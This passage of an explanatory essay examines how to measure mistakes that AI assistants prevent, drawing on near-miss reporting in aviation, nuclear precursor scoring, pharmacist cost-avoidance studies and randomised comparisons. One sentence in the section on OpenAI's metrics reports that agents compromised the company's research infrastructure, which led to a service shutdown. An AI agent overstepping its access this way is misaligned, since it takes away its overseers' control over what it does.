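# Measuring the Mistakes an AI Assistant Prevents

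## What a prevented mistake is, and why it goes uncounted

AI assistants are programs, most of them built on large language models, that do, check or advise on people's work. Some of their value is in what they produce, such as code or a finished analysis, and some is in mistakes that never take effect because the assistant pointed them out in time. For example, a programmer may remove a bug before release, a laboratory may drop a flawed experiment, or a clinician may change a wrong prescription. Researchers have studied the clinical case in Kenya. Preventive value is hard to measure because a prevented mistake leaves no product to count, and people who work on the problem disagree about how to measure it.

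Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has described a typical case. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline (a chain of programs that pass data from one to the next), repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. Such a repair leaves a changed file and a working pipeline, but no trace of what the broken version would have spoiled. An engineer who wanted to know a month later what the repair had been worth would have to guess.

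Mistakes that nobody prevents are much easier to find than prevented ones. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. The company's public revision history lists these changes with dates. If a checker had caught the wrong sign on October 5, the history would not mention the error, and a reader could not tell whether the sign had been corrected or had been right all along.

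### One example, four answers

Suppose an assistant checks 1,000 changes to a company's software, and 100 of them contain one serious mistake each. A *warning* is any statement by the assistant, correct or not, that something is wrong. The assistant gives 90 warnings. Of these, 60 are *catches*, which point to a real mistake, and 30 are *false alarms*, which do not.

Two ratios describe how well the assistant detects mistakes. *Precision* is the share of warnings that are catches, here 60 out of 90, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of all real mistakes that the assistant catches, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Either ratio can be high while the other is low. An assistant that warned about every piece of work would have 100% recall but only 10% precision. One that gave only a single, correct warning would have 100% precision but only 1% recall.

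A catch changes nothing until someone acts on it. The people who did the work act on 50 of the 60 catches by removing the mistake, and each removal is a *correction*. They dismiss or overlook the other ten.

The next steps in the count depend on the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened without the assistant. Most serious work passes through more than one check, such as a colleague's review and automatic tests before release. Suppose these later checks would have removed 35 of the 50 corrected mistakes. The other 15 are *prevented mistakes*, meaning corrected mistakes that no later check would have removed. Many mistakes that get through do no harm, because the faulty code rarely runs or a user works around it. If one in five of the 15 would have done damage, the *prevented harm* is three cases.

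| Count | What it is | What one must know to state it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Warnings | What the assistant wrote |
| 60 | Catches | Whether each warning was right |
| 50 | Corrections | What the authors changed in response |
| 15 | Prevented mistakes | What the later checks would have found |
| 3 | Prevented harms | What the remaining mistakes would have done |

"How many mistakes did it prevent?" therefore has four answers in ordinary speech: 60, 50, 15 or 3. The largest is twenty times the smallest, yet a vendor could advertise 60 and a sceptical customer could reply with 3, and both would be counting correctly. The number of warnings people read per prevented mistake also depends on which count is used. If only the three prevented harms count, people read 90 warnings in total, or 30 for each harm, and ten of those 30 are false.

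The smaller numbers are also the ones nobody can look up. A log holds the 90 warnings, an expert can sort them into catches and false alarms, and a comparison of drafts shows most of the corrections. The 35 can't be observed, because once an author has removed a mistake, nobody can see whether the later checks would have found it. Even the total of 100 is known only because the example stipulates it. In practice, the 40 mistakes that the assistant missed look like sound work until something goes wrong, so an ordinary log of warnings can be used to calculate precision but not recall.

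### Why prevention goes unrewarded

Research on companies and elections suggests that people often do not give credit for prevention, which makes the missing record matter more.

The best-known account of this is Repenning and Sterman's *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (2001), which takes its title from an engineer at a car company. It draws on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to explain why companies adopt quality programmes that work and then let them lapse. In its model, the output of a process is the time people spend working multiplied by the process's capability, for instance usable parts per hour. Time spent on improvement adds to capability after a delay, which is some months for simple machinery and several years for product development. Capability declines if nobody maintains it.

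Managers whose output falls short of target can close the gap in two ways. They can press people to work longer, which Repenning and Sterman call the "Work Harder" loop. This raises output at once, but only while the overtime lasts. Or they can have people look for the root causes of defects, the "Work Smarter" loop. This raises the output of every later hour, but it works slowly and may fail.

Because hours are limited, pressure for output eventually cuts into the time for improvement. In this "Shortcuts" loop, the change looks like a gain at first, because the hours taken from maintenance go into production and capability does not fall right away. Then capability erodes and the gap reopens, wider than before. Managers respond with more pressure, which leaves even less time for improvement. This is the "Reinvestment" loop, and it can also help a firm. A firm that protects its improvement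 time has fewer emergencies and so more time to improve. When Repenning and Sterman simulated a hypothetical process, working harder improved performance at first but later reduced it, while working smarter reduced performance at first but later improved it. They call the downward spiral the capability trap.

Managers inside the trap draw the wrong conclusions from what they see. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a team that is short by six hours of productive work per person per week. Under pressure, people give up two hours of breaks and web-surfing and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output, does not see that four of those hours came from training and improvement, and overrates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. Firms that depend on firefighting also promote the people who save troubled projects, and those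 people go on to favour others like themselves. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress review the "liars' club" because each of them concealed known defects in the hope that someone else's would come out first.

This evidence comes from interviews and cases, with a model built to explain them. It makes the mechanism believable, and the people in the cases clearly recognised it, but it gives no estimate of how much prevention companies lose. Repenning and Sterman are also mainly concerned with removing the causes of defects, whereas an assistant that catches one bug at a time may leave the process that produced it unchanged. The problem of credit still applies to assistants, because people can see a rescue and say when it happened, but they have no such event to point to when a problem was prevented.

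Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared the vote for the president's party in US counties with federal disaster spending in the three years before each of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, which pays for the consequences of a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood control, and controlled for each county's lasting characteristics and for national conditions in each election year. They found that relief won votes for the president's party, with an increase from $1 to $10 per person associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. They found no effect distinguishable from zero for preparedness.

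The preparedness spending that voters overlooked was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the following cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49.4 million, while the extra spending cost $6.7 million. Each dollar saved about $7.37 within one cycle. When they also counted later years, assuming 4% interest and that the works lost 6% of their effect a year, they estimated that a dollar was worth about $15. Healy and Malhotra point out that these are averages, and that the next project in line would probably save less than those the government had already chosen. Despite these returns, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

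This study does not prove that people fail to reward what they cannot see. Healy and Malhotra offer the unseen counterfactual as one of several possible explanations for their result, and they did not test it directly. Some of their other findings suggest a different explanation. Voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, also won no votes, even though it is visible. Since only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, the data cannot show whether voters ignore prevention in particular or public goods in general.

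Some evidence suggests that information affects how voters respond to preparedness spending. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study which found that opposition to such spending came more from missing or mistaken ideas about its advantages over relief than from a lack of experience with disasters. Healy and Malhotra examined Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s that made preparedness a local project involving businesses and community leaders. In the counties that took part, the change in the Democratic vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9% higher than elsewhere. They call this result only suggestive, because other differences between the counties could explain it.

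Nobody can say which houses a particular flood-control grant saved, but Healy and Malhotra estimated the cost of damage that did not occur by comparing thousands of counties over two decades. With a large enough comparison, researchers may be able to detect a benefit that no one can trace in a single case.

### What AI evaluations count now

OpenAI has published two accounts of how its own researchers use AI agents, which are assistants that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) appeared in September. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed on November 18 and covers lines of code changed, research experiments and an index called the OpenAI ECI as outputs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI reported the November figures. The dollar amounts are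 based on list prices, meaning what an outside customer would pay for the agents' work.

| Measure | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent working time, in eight-hour days | 3.1 per workday of human labour (mid-August) | 5.7 a day per researcher |
| Agent use by the median researcher | Over $600 a day (mid-August) | $2,400 a day (October) |
| Agent use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 a day | $23,000 a day |
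| Tasks of two to four human hours that agents finished without help | | 46% in October, 23% in March |
| Tasks of four to eight human hours that agents finished without help | | 35% in October, 13% in March |

The September account adds that experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level in August since tracking began in January 2025.

These figures serve the purpose for which OpenAI collected them. The company can gather them fairly easily and repeatedly, and they show outsiders how much AI research it now delegates to AI, which bears on how fast AI may improve itself. They also reflect real events. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it under tighter restrictions, and the computing power used for one kind of training dropped sharply. Task success is closer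 to a measure of usefulness than hours or dollars are, since it at least measures whether the agent did what the researcher wanted.

OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of code is easy to gather but hard to interpret, that its computing power grew along with the number of experiments, and that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Spending can rise simply because people switch to a more expensive model. Outside evidence supports the caution about code. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, whose estimates appear in the blog post *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), found that AI raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold while the number of software releases rose far less.

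Activity counts can also move in the wrong direction when an assistant prevents a mistake. Suppose a researcher is about to test a model on questions that were accidentally included in its training data. If the assistant gives no warning, the researcher runs the test, puzzles over a result that is too good, has several agents look for the fault and runs the test again. The record then contains two experiments, many hours of agent time and a completed debugging task. If the assistant points out the problem beforehand, the record contains one experiment and a few minutes of use. The researcher ends up with the same knowledge either way, but the assistant that let the mistake through looks more productive. The firefighters in Repenning and Sterman's factories had the same advantage.

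Monitoring training runs for problems is preventive work, so OpenAI's estimate of how often agents succeed at it comes closer to measuring prevention. According to EconoTimes, the company estimated that between August 1 and October 18 agents succeeded without human help in 79% of these monitoring tasks, compared with 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The success rate does not measure how many problems there were, or how many of them a person would have noticed in time.

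The other measure is the decline in requests for help. In September OpenAI reported a fall in the number of posts per day to one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Attendance also declined at several teams' office hours for such questions, and one team stopped holding them. As far as the company knew, the questions had not moved to another channel run by people. OpenAI could detect the decline only because it had records of requests from before the agents took over. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the agents' effect from everything else that changed at the company in 2026.

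### Four views on what to measure

Some people want organisations to log each catch when it happens and have someone judge the harm it averted, which would turn the list of 60 catches into a reasoned estimate of the three harms. Others doubt that anyone can judge, case by case, what would have happened without the catch. They would compare similar work done with and without the assistant, where the number of surviving mistakes in the example would differ by 15. A third group would rather test assistants on past failures and on mistakes planted in the work on purpose, because the testers then know what there is to find and can calculate recall. A fourth group disagrees with all three and thinks nobody should turn catches into a score, because anyone who earns credit for catches has a reason to produce more of them. Economists have a formal theory of this problem.

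## The case for logging each catch and weighing the harm it averted

Organisations that want to log an assistant's catches can borrow methods from aviation, nuclear power and hospital pharmacy. Safety specialists in these fields study *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not, either by luck or because someone stopped them in time. A near miss often starts in the same way as an accident, so investigators can learn from it what they would otherwise learn only from a fatal accident. Supporters of logging want organisations to record every near miss, including each bug an AI assistant catches before release, and estimate how close it came to causing harm.

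### Aviation's confidential reports

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place, narrowly missed the mountain and landed safely. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to pass the details on to pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976, to these two flights.

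The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it so that people do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Anyone may file a report. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,418 from other civilian pilots and 1,302 from flight attendants. Most of the rest came from military staff, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers.

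Several rules protect the people who report. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify them. Federal regulations, quoted in a NASA presentation on the system (2016), forbid the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, the reporter can still avoid a penalty under certain conditions. These include filing the report within ten days and having no violation on record from the previous five years, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

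Analysts read each report, and when one points to a hazard they send an alert to an organisation that can address it. They sent 36 alerts in February 2026, including 13 about airports and eight about air traffic control. Since 1976 the system has received more than 2.3 million reports and produced over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA also publishes a searchable database and a monthly newsletter so pilots can learn from others' mistakes. NASA says the reports contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential conversation at critical stages of a flight.

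NASA does not estimate how many accidents its reporting system has prevented, and calls the number "unknowable". The number of reports is no substitute. In 2023 the system was on course to receive more than 100,000 reports, 52% more than in 2020. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* gives NASA's interpretation in its title. That interpretation may be right, but airlines flew far less in 2020 because of the pandemic, and a real increase in danger would also produce more reports. According to the reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, people often mistake the reports for a statistically valid dataset.

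A company that logs an assistant's catches would face the same difficulty. If the number of catches doubles in a year, the assistant may have improved, the programmers may have become careless, or the company may simply have written more code. Dividing the catches by the number of code changes accounts only for the last possibility.

### Scoring a near miss at a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quantifies near misses through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how likely an event at a nuclear plant was to end in damage to the reactor core. The NRC created the programme after two reviews urged it to learn more from what happens at working plants. One of those reviews followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

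The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Plant operators must report certain kinds of events. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory compare each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of safety equipment, and screen out about 85% of the reports. An NRC analyst examines the rest and can often dismiss an event with a simple calculation.

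If that is not enough, the analyst turns to a computer model of the plant, which combines the failure probabilities of its equipment and operators. The analyst marks whatever failed during the event as failed, but generally leaves the failure probability unchanged for equipment that worked, because it might have failed on another day. The model gives the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong. The NRC calls an event a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, although the threshold is higher at some plants for events that begin with a reactor shutdown. It calls a precursor "significant" if the chance is at least one in 1,000, and reports it to Congress.

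A storm in 2020 shows how the scoring works. On August 10, winds of more than 100 miles per hour struck the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. At 12:35 a disturbance on the grid started the plant's two emergency diesel generators. Fourteen minutes later the plant lost outside power and the reactor shut down automatically, leaving the diesels to run the safety equipment. That night, debris clogged a strainer in one diesel's cooling-water supply, and operators opened a bypass around it. Outside power came back after about 25 hours. The core was not damaged, and inspectors found no violations that were more than minor.

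Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, calculated how close the plant had come to an accident. The analysis treated the loss of outside power as certain and assumed that nobody could have restored it within 12 hours. It also counted as failed any equipment that had broken down or was out of service, including the clogged strainer, two pumps in the control rod system and a fire pump under maintenance. The model then added up the probabilities of the ways the rest of the plant could have failed. The most likely sequence, in which both diesels stop, two high-pressure systems for pumping water into the reactor fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes, made up about 35% of the risk. The mean estimate of the total probability of an accident was 8 in 10,000, with an uncertainty range from 1 to 20 in 10,000.

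The plant also owned portable pumps and generators, which the industry calls FLEX equipment. After the storm, the staff discussed moving this equipment into position and decided not to. When Hunter ran the model without it, the chance of core damage rose to 78 in 10,000, almost ten times as high. The equipment lowered the risk during this event by about 70 in 10,000, even though nobody switched it on. People who want to log an assistant's catches want to make the same kind of estimate of a safeguard's value in a case where nothing went wrong.

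The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. In the preliminary analysis, the chance of core damage was 1 in 1,000, which is high enough to count as significant. The plant's owner and an industry group then sent comments, and the NRC agreed that operators could have restored outside power within 24 hours. The NRC's *Public Meeting to Share Risk Insights* (2021) reports that this change lowered the result to 8 in 10,000, just below the threshold. If people were five times as likely to make mistakes with the portable equipment as in the model, the figure would be 19 in 10,000.

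Still, the NRC published its assumptions, so the owner could dispute one of them and outsiders can see what difference that assumption made. The agency also ran a similar storm through its models of other plants. It found no reason to order any shutdowns, but found that portable equipment reduced the risk by a factor of 1.5 to 11.5. It arranged to share its findings with the industry. The airline whose crew had narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 had no comparable way to warn other airlines.

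### Pricing a pharmacist's correction

Hospital pharmacists who check prescriptions do much the same job as an AI assistant that checks code. Both read someone else's work, point out problems and leave the decision to its author. *Implementation and pharmacoeconomic analysis of a clinical staff pharmacist practice model* (Nesbit et al., 2001) reports that pharmacists at an academic medical centre made 4,959 such interventions in a year. It values the harm avoided at $488,436, in addition to $92,076 saved directly on drug costs.

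In their method, a reviewer judges how likely the patient would have been to suffer an *adverse drug event* (harm connected with medication) if the pharmacist had not stepped in. The reviewer chooses one of five probabilities and multiplies it by the average cost of such an event. Adding up the results gives the total cost avoided.

Gallagher, Byrne and colleagues (2014), in *Cost-outcome description of clinical pharmacist interventions in a university teaching hospital*, applied this method to 4,257 interventions at a hospital in Cork, Ireland, using a cost of €1,057 per event. The table shows their scale, with an example of each level. The last two columns apply the scale to the 50 corrections in the software example, assuming the bugs were spread across the levels in the same proportions as the prescriptions.

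| Judged chance of harm | Example from Cork | Share of interventions | Corrections, out of 50 | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switch to a similar drug only because it is cheaper | 19.7% | 10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Regular bone-strengthening drug left off the hospital chart | 16.0% | 8 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | Antibiotic taken twice a day instead of three times | 35.6% | 18 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | Diabetes drug not reduced for a patient with weak kidneys | 25.9% | 13 | 5.2 |
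| 0.6 | Heart drug added without lowering the dose of another that it interacts with | 2.8% | 1 | 0.6 |

The expected harms add up to about 7.7. If each software failure costs the company $10,000, the 50 corrections appear to be worth $77,000. But in the example, only three harms would have occurred, costing $30,000. The estimate is too high because a reviewer who considers only the bug and its consequences overlooks the later checks, which would have removed 35 of the 50 mistakes anyway. Counting only the 30% that would have got through reduces the estimate from 7.7 harms to 2.3.

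The Cork results were just as sensitive to assumptions. Gallagher and colleagues estimated that the interventions avoided €708,221 in costs and took €81,942 of pharmacists' time, a ratio of 8.64 to 1. The hospital had recorded doctors accepting only 1,275 of the suggestions, and it did not know what they had decided about another 2,921. The ratio falls to 2.59 if only the known acceptances count, and rises to 47.28 if all the suggestions count and each adverse event costs as much as the highest published estimate. A later study in Qatar, *Evaluating the economic impact of clinical pharmacist interventions*, avoided the uncertainty about acceptance by excluding any suggestion that a doctor had not approved.

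Reviewers also disagree about the probabilities. At the Cork hospital, three reviewers agreed fairly well on a sample of 100 interventions. But Ronan, Shannon and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in an Irish University Teaching Hospital*, had five people use the same scale at another hospital in the city, and their agreement ranged from 0.003 to 0.623 on kappa, a statistic where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Going by the median rating, 66% of the interventions had a medium or high chance of preventing harm, compared with 29% in the earlier study. The second hospital may have had worse mistakes or stricter reviewers, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

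Pharmacy researchers have criticised this kind of study. Narayan, Abraham and colleagues (2021) reviewed 39 of them in *Methods used to attribute costs avoided from pharmacist interventions in acute care* and concluded that their estimates were probably too high. Only one study gave both a probability of harm and the cost of that particular harm. Only 11 identified a specific harm, according to the journalist Jolynn Tumolo's summary of the review. *Proposed guidance on cost-avoidance studies in pharmacy practice* calls such studies "low-level evidence", suitable for planning a clinical trial.

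These criticisms weaken the totals in euros or dollars most. The scores can be more useful to a hospital that wants to know which of its pharmacists' catches matter most, because a reviewer who rates every catch at twice its true value still ranks them in the right order.

### Logs of what AI has caught

An AI assistant's work is easier to log than a pharmacist's, because the original draft, the warning and the change are usually already on file. A company would have to add which checks came later and how the mistake could have caused harm. If it had thousands of catches, it could do as the NRC does and first set aside the trivial ones by rule, which would leave reviewers more time for the rest.

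Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws found through Project Glasswing, in which the company and its partners use an AI model called Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in software. By May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and outside security firms had assessed 1,752 of the reported flaws that the model rated high or critical. The firms confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real and agreed with the severity rating for 1,094.

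Maintainers have fixed far fewer. The security firm VulnCheck considers AI tools very useful for finding flaws, but it examined the ledger and found many discrepancies in the data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. In the software example's terms, the 4,866 are at most catches, not yet corrections.

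Even an unrepaired flaw usually does no damage. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. At that rate, the 217 repairs would have kept attackers from exploiting about three flaws, and repairing everything on the list would raise that number to about 71. These estimates are rough because the flaws in the ledger may be more dangerous than average and attackers also have AI tools. Supporters of logging would replace the average with a score for each flaw, based on how many people use the software, whether an outsider can reach the faulty code and what an attacker could do with it.

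The harm averted has to be estimated even when the amount at stake is known. In one Glasswing case, Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The model saved the full amount only if no one else would have stopped the transfer and the bank could not have recovered the money afterwards.

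A log from medicine shows more clearly what people had missed. *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LiON, a system that looks for liver cancer on CT scans. The researchers trained it on 6,443 patients, tested it on past scans from 22,251 others and then used it in the routine care of 10,333 patients as an additional reader alongside the radiologists. LiON scored a patient with a malignant lesion higher than a patient without one in about 95% of comparisons.

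With LiON's help, doctors found 51 lesions they had overlooked, 15 of them malignant. They amended 37 radiology reports and referred 22 cases to a team of specialists, and some patients' treatment changed. This is good evidence that LiON led to corrections, because doctors changed reports they had already written. It is weaker evidence that LiON prevented harm. The trial used LiON for every patient, so there was no comparison group to show how many of the 15 cancers a later scan would have found in time, or whether earlier treatment helped. Zhang and colleagues call for comparative studies.

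### Do small mistakes predict large ones?

Most entries in any log will be minor. Safety managers have often assumed that minor events predict major ones, an idea that comes largely from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Heinrich estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

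Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, disputed this in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check the ratio. Manuele also argued that serious injuries often have different causes from the frequent minor ones. At BP's Texas City refinery, the personal injury record was improving before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. The refinery's managers had learned little about the risk of an explosion from counting cuts and falls.

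The NRC's scores show that a simple count can mislead. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that of 63,005 events and conditions evaluated from 1969 to 2005, only 262 passed the one-in-a-million threshold and only three had more than a one-in-ten chance of core damage. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors over ten years. Two, including the Duane Arnold storm, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Preventing the other 72 would have cut the number of precursors by 97% but the risk by only about 35%.

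Small events help predict large ones when they have the same cause. The near miss at Dulles was a good predictor of the crash because both crews misunderstood the same clearance. A programmer who keeps forgetting to check a user's permissions will probably cause a security problem eventually, but a hundred misspelt labels are little help in predicting the next loss of data. This is a reason to sort a log by cause and weigh its entries rather than rely on the total.

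### Hindsight and false comfort

Reviewers score a catch after the assistant has pointed out the mistake, when it is hard to imagine missing it. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how an event had turned out gave that outcome a higher probability than people who did not know. Hindsight could distort the scores in either direction. A reviewer may score a catch too low because the bug now seems obvious enough that a colleague would have spotted it, or too high because they have just read the assistant's explanation of how the bug could destroy a database.

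A company can test its reviewers by having them score mistakes that the assistant missed and that were discovered later, without telling them what happened. In the software example, the assistant misses 40 mistakes. If later checks remove 70% of them, as they would have with the corrected ones, 12 get through. If one in five of those does damage, there are between two and three harms, or about 6% of the 40. If the reviewers gave the 40 an average score of 15%, roughly what the Cork scale gives for the 50 corrections, their scores would be about two and a half times too high. Correcting for this would reduce the 7.7 expected harms to about three.

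The correction works only if missed mistakes resemble the ones the assistant catches, and missed mistakes are probably harder to spot. Some will never be discovered, and with so few harms the company would need several years of records. But the company would at least be comparing its reviewers' judgement with something that happened.

A log may also make people careless. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), had participants evaluate the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were always the same, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and higher than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a rover on Mars through bad weather. Those who knew of earlier near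 misses were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same information about the odds.

This is a problem for the claim that near misses are free information, because people may draw the wrong lesson from them. A team that sees 50 corrections in its log may conclude that its process is safe and check its own work less carefully. In later experiments, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more cautious when an account of a near miss stressed how close it had come to disaster. A log entry that records only that the assistant caught a missing permission check is likely to reassure its readers. They may react differently if it also records that two colleagues had already approved the code and that the release was due that evening.

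## The case for comparing work done with and without the assistant

Nobody can check a reviewer's score for a single catch, however carefully the reviewer made it. People who run clinical trials and statisticians who study cause and effect would instead randomly assign work to be done with or without the assistant, then compare the harm in the two groups. The difference estimates how much harm the assistant prevented, and it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of what would have happened. It also reflects harm the assistant causes, which a log of catches leaves out, such as when a false alarm persuades someone to change work that was right.

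### Four kinds of case

The reasoning uses *potential outcomes*, an idea that the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 for farming experiments and Donald Rubin extended in 1974. Suppose a hospital tests an assistant that checks prescriptions. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one if the doctor has the assistant and one if the doctor does not. The hospital treats each patient once, so it sees only one of the two.

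If the only possible results are harm and no harm, there are four kinds of patient. Some come to harm with or without the assistant, and some are safe either way. Others come to harm only without the assistant, so using it saves them. The rest come to harm only with it, perhaps because it talks the doctor out of a correct dose.

The hospital randomly assigns 1,000 patients to care with the assistant and 1,000 to care without it. Thirty patients come to harm with the assistant and 50 without it. Because the assignment is random, each group shows roughly what would have happened to the other, so the assistant reduced the number of patients harmed by about 20 per 1,000.

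The difference of 20 is the number of patients the assistant saved minus the number it harmed. The 50 who come to harm without the assistant are those it would have saved plus those who come to harm either way. The 30 who come to harm with it are those it harmed plus the same patients who come to harm either way. Subtraction cancels this shared group, which can number anywhere from 0 to 30 because it is part of both totals. The assistant could therefore have saved 20 patients and harmed nobody, if the shared group is 30, or saved 50 and harmed 30 others, if it is 0.

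| Kind of patient | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Fewest saved | Most saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed either way | Harm | Harm | 30 | 0 |
| Saved by the assistant | Harm | No harm | 20 | 50 |
| Harmed by the assistant | No harm | Harm | 0 | 30 |
| Safe either way | No harm | No harm | 950 | 920 |

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) gives the general rule. Let *p* be the rate of harm without the assistant and *q* the rate with it. The share of patients saved is at least *p* − *q* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p* and 1 − *q*. Here *p* is 5% and *q* is 3%, so the share is between 2% and 5%. Tian and Pearl proved that these bounds are the tightest that trial results alone can support. A larger trial would measure *p* and *q* more precisely, but the range from 2% to 5% would remain.

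The same mathematics limits what anyone can say about one patient. For a patient in the assisted group who stayed safe, the chance that the assistant prevented harm is between 20 and 50 in 970, or about 2% to 5%. For a patient in the unassisted group who came to harm, the chance that the assistant would have prevented it is between 20 and 50 in 50, or 40% to 100%.

According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a party responsible for an injury only if exposure more than doubled the risk, because the exposure then probably caused the injury. If a harmed patient sued the hospital for not using the assistant, the patient would lose under that rule, because the risk is 5% without the assistant and 3% with it, a ratio of only 1.67. Yet the chance that the assistant would have prevented the injury could be well above half.

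### Narrowing the range

If we assume the assistant never harms anyone, the range narrows to a single value, because the number saved then equals the net effect, 20. Tian and Pearl call this assumption *monotonicity*. It is reasonable for some safeguards, but harder to believe of an assistant that gives false alarms or whose users may stop checking their own work.

The hospital could instead examine the 30 patients who came to harm in the assisted group. If it established that 18 of them would have received the same prescription and suffered the same harm without the assistant, then at most 12 were harmed by it, and at most 32 were saved. This requires some of the case-by-case judgement that trialists wanted to avoid, although the reviewers have only 30 cases to judge and the trial limits how wrong they can be.

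Cai (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* that sorting patients into groups also helps and needs no further assumptions. Suppose that, both with and without the assistant, half of the patients have simple prescriptions and half have complicated ones. With the assistant, the number of patients harmed rises from 5 to 10 among the simple cases and falls from 45 to 20 among the complicated ones. The total still falls from 50 to 30. The assistant must have harmed at least five patients with simple prescriptions and saved at least 25 with complicated ones, so the range for the number saved is now 25 to 50. The hospital has also learned to switch the assistant off for simple prescriptions.

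Timing complicates the count further. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins (1988) imagined a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, compared with the 18 expected without the radiation. Six of the 24 cases occur in the last five years. The radiation may have caused six cases and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, harming all 24 soldiers, though only six would otherwise have been free of leukaemia at the 20-year mark. Both explanations fit the data exactly, and studying more soldiers would not show which is right.

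Greenland and Robins point out that prevention has the same ambiguity in reverse. An assistant might delay a server failure from March to September. A year-long trial would count the server as failing either way and give the assistant no credit for the six extra months of service. Where timing matters, they suggest measuring it directly, for example as the average number of years of life lost. A software company could compare the average time to failure in the two groups.

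### Failures that the assistant causes

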